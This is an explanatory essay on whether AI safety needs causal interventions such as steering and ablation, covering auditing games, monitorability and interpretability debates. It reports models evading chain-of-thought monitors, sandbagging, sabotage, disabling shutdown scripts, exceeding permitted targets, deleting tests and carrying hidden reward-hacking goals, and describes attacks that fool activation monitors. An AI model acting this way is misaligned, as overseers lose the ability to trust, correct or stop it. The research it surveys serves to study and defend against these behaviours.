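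Methods that change only the prompt or the data may also have a hidden weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment that a contextual trigger brings out. For example, a model trained with inoculation prompting can behave well in ordinary tests but worse than an untreated model when the evil instruction used in training appears again. The paper doesn't test preventative steering, on the grounds that companies don't commonly use it in production. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests one reason they don't, which is that changing a prompt is much simpler than changing the training procedure.

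### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation finetuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse of preventative steering. It erases the unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout finetuning, much as Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT, so the model has to fit the examples without that concept. The goal is for the model not to rely on the concept even after the researchers stop erasing it.

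In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers removed a subspace linked to a misaligned persona throughout a harmful finetune. The rate of broad misalignment was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when they removed a random subspace of the same size at the same layers. Misaligned answers appeared in 58 of 83 groups of questions without any intervention, and in none with the persona subspace removed.

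Two further experiments help explain the effect. Adding the subspace to the activations of a model that had never had the harmful training made it broadly misaligned, and adding more of it made the misalignment worse. Erasing the subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations gave no protection. The protection therefore seems to come from making the persona unavailable to the model during training.

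Knowledge of the model's internals clearly improved the result in this case, because ablation succeeded or failed depending on which subspace was chosen. But the comparison with a random subspace doesn't show that ablation works better than good training data. Ablation could also have side effects, depending on the concept removed. A model that can't represent a malicious character during training may be worse at learning legitimate tasks that need one, such as writing fiction or recognising a scam.

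### Repairing a model after the damage

Steering works less well at repairing a model that is already misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), finetuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty, with a vector from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Much of the model's other misbehaviour remained even though its score on a separate honesty test rose to between 75% and 79%, well above the original model's 56%.

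*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) is the one direct comparison of steering and further finetuning. One round of finetuning on harmless examples cut an average misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering reduced it less, and neither method fully restored the model.

### A hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Steering has come close to large-scale use as a safeguard. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced measures in the system card to make the model less useful for developing frontier language models, including building the systems that train them. The company was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. The original wording, which Simon Willison (2026) copied onto his blog, listed prompt modification, steering vectors and finetuning of a small number of parameters as possible methods,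 and said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics feared secret changes would make it impossible to benchmark the model or rely on it for public-interest research. AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Anthropic gave in late the next day.

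The first version of the safeguard made a hidden change to the model's capabilities while it ran. According to the revised card, dated June 11, Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that detects the same kind of request. In Anthropic's apps, the request now goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is told. Programs that connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless their developers have opted into the same fallback. The original card named steering vectors only as one of several possible methods, so it doesn't establish that the launched version used them.

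The card also reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's practical reason for secrecy. If users can see when a safeguard acts, they can test what triggers it, so the company has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Mowshowitz accepts this but thinks the hidden version was worse, because anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. A user can't tell the effect of a steering vector from an ordinary mistake. Sending the request to a weaker model avoids that problem, and it doesn't require Anthropic to know anything about how Fable 5 works inside.

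## Does AI safety research need causal interventions?

Anthropic's revised safeguard for Fable 5 works without any knowledge of the model's internals, and so does filtering hazardous texts out of the training data. If measures like these can make models safer, it isn't obvious that safety researchers have to change activations or weights at all. People who argue about this often have one of three different claims in mind:

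- Interventions are useful, because they help with at least some safety tasks.
- Interventions are the best use of effort, because the same time and money would reduce risk less if researchers spent it on something else.
- Nobody can assure the safety of a powerful model without interventions, because all other evidence leaves too much room for error.

One clear success is enough to show that causal interventions are useful, and suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude models is probably one. Researchers have to compare interventions with other methods on the same task to show that they are the best use of effort. They also have to explain why every alternative falls short before they can conclude that safety depends on interventions.

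The best-known arguments are about interpretability as a whole, which includes reading activations without changing them. Some interventions, such as the unlearning method that pushes activations in a random direction, involve hardly any interpretation. An argument against interpretability may therefore not weaken the case for interventions.

### Which safety tasks need causal knowledge?

Developers can build a monitor for deception without causal interventions, because the monitor only has to predict deception. A probe can do this even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Developers can test the probe on examples where they know the truth, measuring how many deceptive answers it catches and how many false alarms it raises. However, the correlation may break on new kinds of text. If ablation showed that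 a model can't deceive without a certain direction, we would have more reason to trust a monitor that reads that direction.

Diagnosing a model's bad behaviour means finding its cause. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test. It may have misunderstood the instructions, or it may be trying to get a better score. Clearer instructions would fix the first problem but not the second. To find out which explanation is right, we have to change one suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

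Often we can find a cause of a model's behavior by editing the prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises with a limited set of permitted targets. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, this happened much less often when the testers added that anything not listed was out of scope. The prompt's vague wording was therefore part of the cause, and the testers could show this without access to the model's activations.

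Interventions inside the model become important when changing the prompt can't isolate the suspected cause. If we suspect that a model behaves well because it internally represents the scenario as a test, without saying so in its output, rewriting the scenario to look more realistic also changes many of the scenario's other features.

To repair a model, researchers need to know what a change will do, which is different from knowing why the problem arose. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, adding well-chosen harmless examples to the training data prevented emergent misalignment about as well as steering did. Testing a model before and after a repair shows the repair's effect only on the cases tested. Jose and Stastny's model passed tests of its new belief but later learned broader misconduct anyway. Knowing the mechanism could help researchers predict what happens outside the tests.

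### When behaviour and written reasoning are not enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the field should put more effort into understanding models from the inside. He hopes to have the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. But an MRI scan observes a brain without changing it, so the comparison supports better tools for reading activations at least as much as it supports interventions. Researchers would use interventions to check whether a pattern they found in the activations affects the model's behavior.

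In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the more demanding goal of fully understanding networks. Programmers look for the cause of a bug, instead of changing the code until the tests pass, for a similar reason. A fix that only hides the symptom can fail on the next input. This is a good reason to want full understanding, but it isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it. Wang and colleagues needed 26 attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence, and their explanation left out what the MLPs do. The case for the ambitious goal therefore depends on whether partial understanding is already useful.

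Recent results from OpenAI have strengthened the case for looking inside models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that this monitoring works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

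OpenAI measured this control by asking models to alter their reasoning in specified ways. Financial Express reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra took actions without writing any reasoning.

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* also describe a decline in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. The trend seems to be continuing, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring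 better in some tests and shows more signs of evaluation awareness.

Future architectures could make the problem worse. Astra is a looped transformer. It passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra itself.

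All this makes evidence from outside the written reasoning more valuable, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought. But these techniques don't have to be interventions. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring, which reads a model's activations without intervening on them. Developers can also monitor what a model does, such as which files it changes.

A stronger claim is that nobody can assure safety without interventions. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive, a model that detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, and its written reasoning may omit important factors. Someone who accepts all three points might conclude that developers can establish whether a model is safe only by examining its internals.

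Even if this shows that other evidence is insufficient, interventions may be insufficient too. No known test detects every hidden pathway, and several explanations can pass the same set of swaps. Developers can also restrict what a model can do, so that they need less confidence in its behavior. OpenAI's precautions for Astra include stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does inside the company. Such measures may also fail, but anyone who claims that interventions are indispensable has to show that these measures will fail.

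### Is the search for mechanisms a mistake?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early case against interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reviewed the ways it was supposed to reduce risk and found most of them unconvincing. He thought that auditing a model for deception with interpretability tools was out of reach, and that measures to prevent deception were more workable.

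In later auditing exercises, auditors with interpretability tools uncovered goals that researchers had deliberately planted in models, which partly contradicts Segerie. But nobody has shown that the same tools would find deception that arose by itself. Segerie's point about priorities is harder to dismiss than his point about feasibility, because a method can work and still be a worse use of effort than prevention.

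Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. They argue that behaviour in such systems emerges from many weak interactions, and that studying the smallest parts is the wrong place to start.

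They also argue that frontier models are too large to explain fully in a form people can work with. A model's weights fill terabytes, while a usable explanation fills perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much simpler model should have been enough. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model, but researchers usually want to explain one behaviour. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small picks a name can be stated in one sentence, and it correctly predicted that the model would make more mistakes on a certain kind of sentence. But the worry about unusual cases still applies to narrow explanations, because an account that holds for one sentence template may not cover the rare prompt on which a model does something dangerous.

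Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". One popular method for showing which parts of an image matter to a classifier gave almost the same result after researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. DeepMind took months to study how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla handled one task, and the components it found explained less when the format of the question changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind deprioritised its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

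That verdict was harsh in May 2025 and is harder to defend now that Anthropic has steered several models before release to see how far their good behaviour depends on recognising that they are being tested. More importantly, Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour a kind of intervention called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. They credit it with making models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to intervene on large-scale patterns or on single components and circuits.

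Some critics object to the causal approach itself, arguing that a network can carry out the same behaviour in many ways, so finding one cause doesn't show that removing it will stop the behaviour. Self-repair is part of their evidence. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, later layers typically restored about 70% of what removing a layer had taken away.

The critics also cite a 2024 study in which Luke Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that read a model's activations. They searched for inputs that would make the model produce harmful output while its activations looked harmless. The attacks got harmful output more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost nothing. The researchers then retrained a monitor on all earlier attacks and found a new attack that beat it, and they repeated this more than 70 times.

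This result shows that harmful behaviour doesn't need one particular pattern of activity. But the attackers optimised their inputs directly against the monitors, which a model in ordinary use doesn't do. The monitors also relied on correlation, so their failure is mainly a reason not to rely on reading activations alone. Interventions have a related problem, because blocking one route to a behaviour may leave others open. The objection therefore applies most to treating a successful ablation as a guarantee, and less to using it to learn what a model does on the inputs it normally gets.

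### The pragmatic position

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved to a middle position in 2025. It stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chooses problems that matter for safety and turns each into a task with a measurable result. It tries the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's reasoning, changing the prompt, steering the model or training a probe, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

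One of their investigations shows how this saves work. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

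Searching for a self-preservation circuit would have taken a lot of work and might have misled the team. But clarifying the instruction doesn't always settle the question. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The next step would be to examine these models' internals, which outsiders can't do because OpenAI keeps the weights private.

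Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fits this approach. Anthropic didn't first have to explain how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoder features, which take much more work to obtain, had no clear advantage over vectors from simple pairs of prompts. Someone can therefore give up on complete explanations and still consider interventions essential.

Researchers may treat success on the task as a substitute for understanding the model. A lie detector that only recognises a model's explicit plans to lie would do well on a benchmark full of such plans but miss lies told without one. Interventions have the same problem. A flexible search found a "carry" direction in Llama-3.1-8B that could change the answers to sums, but the model hardly used it for adding. Nanda's team acknowledges this risk and recommends asking regularly how a task might differ from the real goal.

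Choosing a better task can reduce the conflict. Predicting well what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried requires some of the understanding that critics fear losing. Wang and colleagues' prediction about repeated names was such a test.

Other critics worry that a field that drops projects without quick results may never make major discoveries, which often come from people who can't say in advance what their work is for. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science but thinks too many already do. Neither side has data on how much of each kind of work the field needs, so the disagreement is about research strategy and how much time is left before powerful systems arrive. Comparing methods can at least show which ones currently work.

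### Finding a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a secret flaw and another group tries to find it. In the best-known example, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a goal connected with reward hacking and to conceal it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

The teams' success doesn't show that interventions were responsible, because the teams had also received training data. A small part of that data consisted of the suspicious documents that had given the model its goal, so a good search of the data could bring a team much closer to finding that goal.

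Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data mattered most.

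In one published transcript, an agent got the idea from the interpretability tool that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new problem.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

A result from one model may depend on how researchers trained it. For a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers but treating everyone else normally. They implanted each behaviour by training on either conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of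 two methods (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confession and about 2% after the stronger of the two methods.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and use one additional tool, and then made up to ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was correct. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target model and tool.

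| Additional tool | Changes or reads activations? | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, in batches | No | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | No | 53.2 |
| Finishing a reply that someone else began, in batches | No | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | No | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9 |
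| Steering towards honesty | Changes them | 22.3 |

The best tools used only prompts, but they helped only when a second model wrote varied prompts in batches of up to 100. The auditor used the same techniques badly when it had to write every prompt itself. Much of the advantage therefore came from trying many different prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use the model's internals. Three only read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words. The other two steered the model by changing its activations. One steered it towards honesty, and the other towards the state it is in when someone has started its reply for it with the beginning of a confession.

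These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training against confession. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Honesty steering lowered the success rate by far the most, and these figures imply that the other four tools had an average advantage of about 3 points.

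Neither reading nor steering was clearly better. The activation oracle and steering towards confession were the two best internal tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering was the worst tool because it often made models confess to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the auditor then wasted time on false leads.

Instead of steering a model towards confession, researchers can start its reply with a confession. This is easier and uses text, rather than an intervention inside the model, to produce a similar state. In batches, it succeeded in 51.6% of audits.

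In some individual cases, information from inside the model made a large difference. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. In 16 audits of one of these models, the auditor found this once using chat alone, 8 times using the sparse autoencoder, and 14 times using the activation oracle. But it found this 15 times using each of two batch tools. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped, but the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits when it let the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the auditor what to test.

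These results favour external tools for now, but mostly because the models trained on documents tended to reproduce those documents when asked to continue raw text. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

The comparison was also uneven, because the auditor could give the batch tools a hint about what to look for, while the three tools that read activations always used the same 50 prompts. A more capable auditor might also learn more from the activation-reading tools. When a model had learned to hardcode answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

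*AuditBench*'s results show that steering isn't a dependable way to discover an unknown behaviour. The paper didn't test activation patching, ablation or circuit-finding. Patching is designed to test a specific hypothesis, and the results provide little evidence about whether interventions help an auditor who already has one.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Finding hidden behavior is harder when some of the models have none. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that didn't. The team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

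The investigators first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. The probes did better than the external methods and correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the harmless habits also set off false alarms. A monitor based on correlation fails in this way when someone deliberately changes the conditions.

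For the next 80 hours, the investigators could also train the models. Finetuning on one correct answer from the test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model and helped the team identify the one it had missed. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still got only two of the five right, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it can't reliably show which models were sandbagging. It was the most effective method in the game. It counts as an intervention because it changes the weights, but it didn't require locating anything inside the model first. It may work less well on a model that reasons about when to underperform, because the models in the game had only been trained to follow a rule.

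After learning the answers, the investigators tried several other methods, including sparse autoencoders and adding random noise inside the models. Some looked promising, but success when the answers are already known is weak evidence that these methods would have worked during the game.

Auditors did better on an easier test than in the sandbagging game. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't accuse either of two harmless models. The difference suggests that concealment and misleading quirks are the main difficulty, so this result is little reassurance about models that try to hide sabotage.

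### Can reading activations explain a behaviour?

Auditing games mostly concern what a model does. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools that read activations help to explain why a model behaves as it does. They built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts, edits the prompt and runs the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a model from Google's Gemma family made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

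The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some trials, it could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools tested were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictors.

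The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. The tools almost never indicated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Lasri and colleagues found the same limitation when using probes on BERT.

Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, argue that some reassurances in the company's system cards depend on causal claims. A statement such as "the model viewed the permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it not seen the bypass as legitimate. They think readings of activations are only suggestive evidence for such a claim, and recommend testing it by changing the prompt or the activations.

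Their experiment may understate how useful the tools are, because it mostly covered simple behaviour such as coding mistakes. A model's representation of deceiving a grader might be easier to read than that of a coding mistake. The experiment also used only cases where anyone with access to the model could find the answer by editing the prompt, without intervening on activations. Interventions matter more for causes that editing the prompt can't isolate, such as a model's unstated belief that the scenario is only a test.
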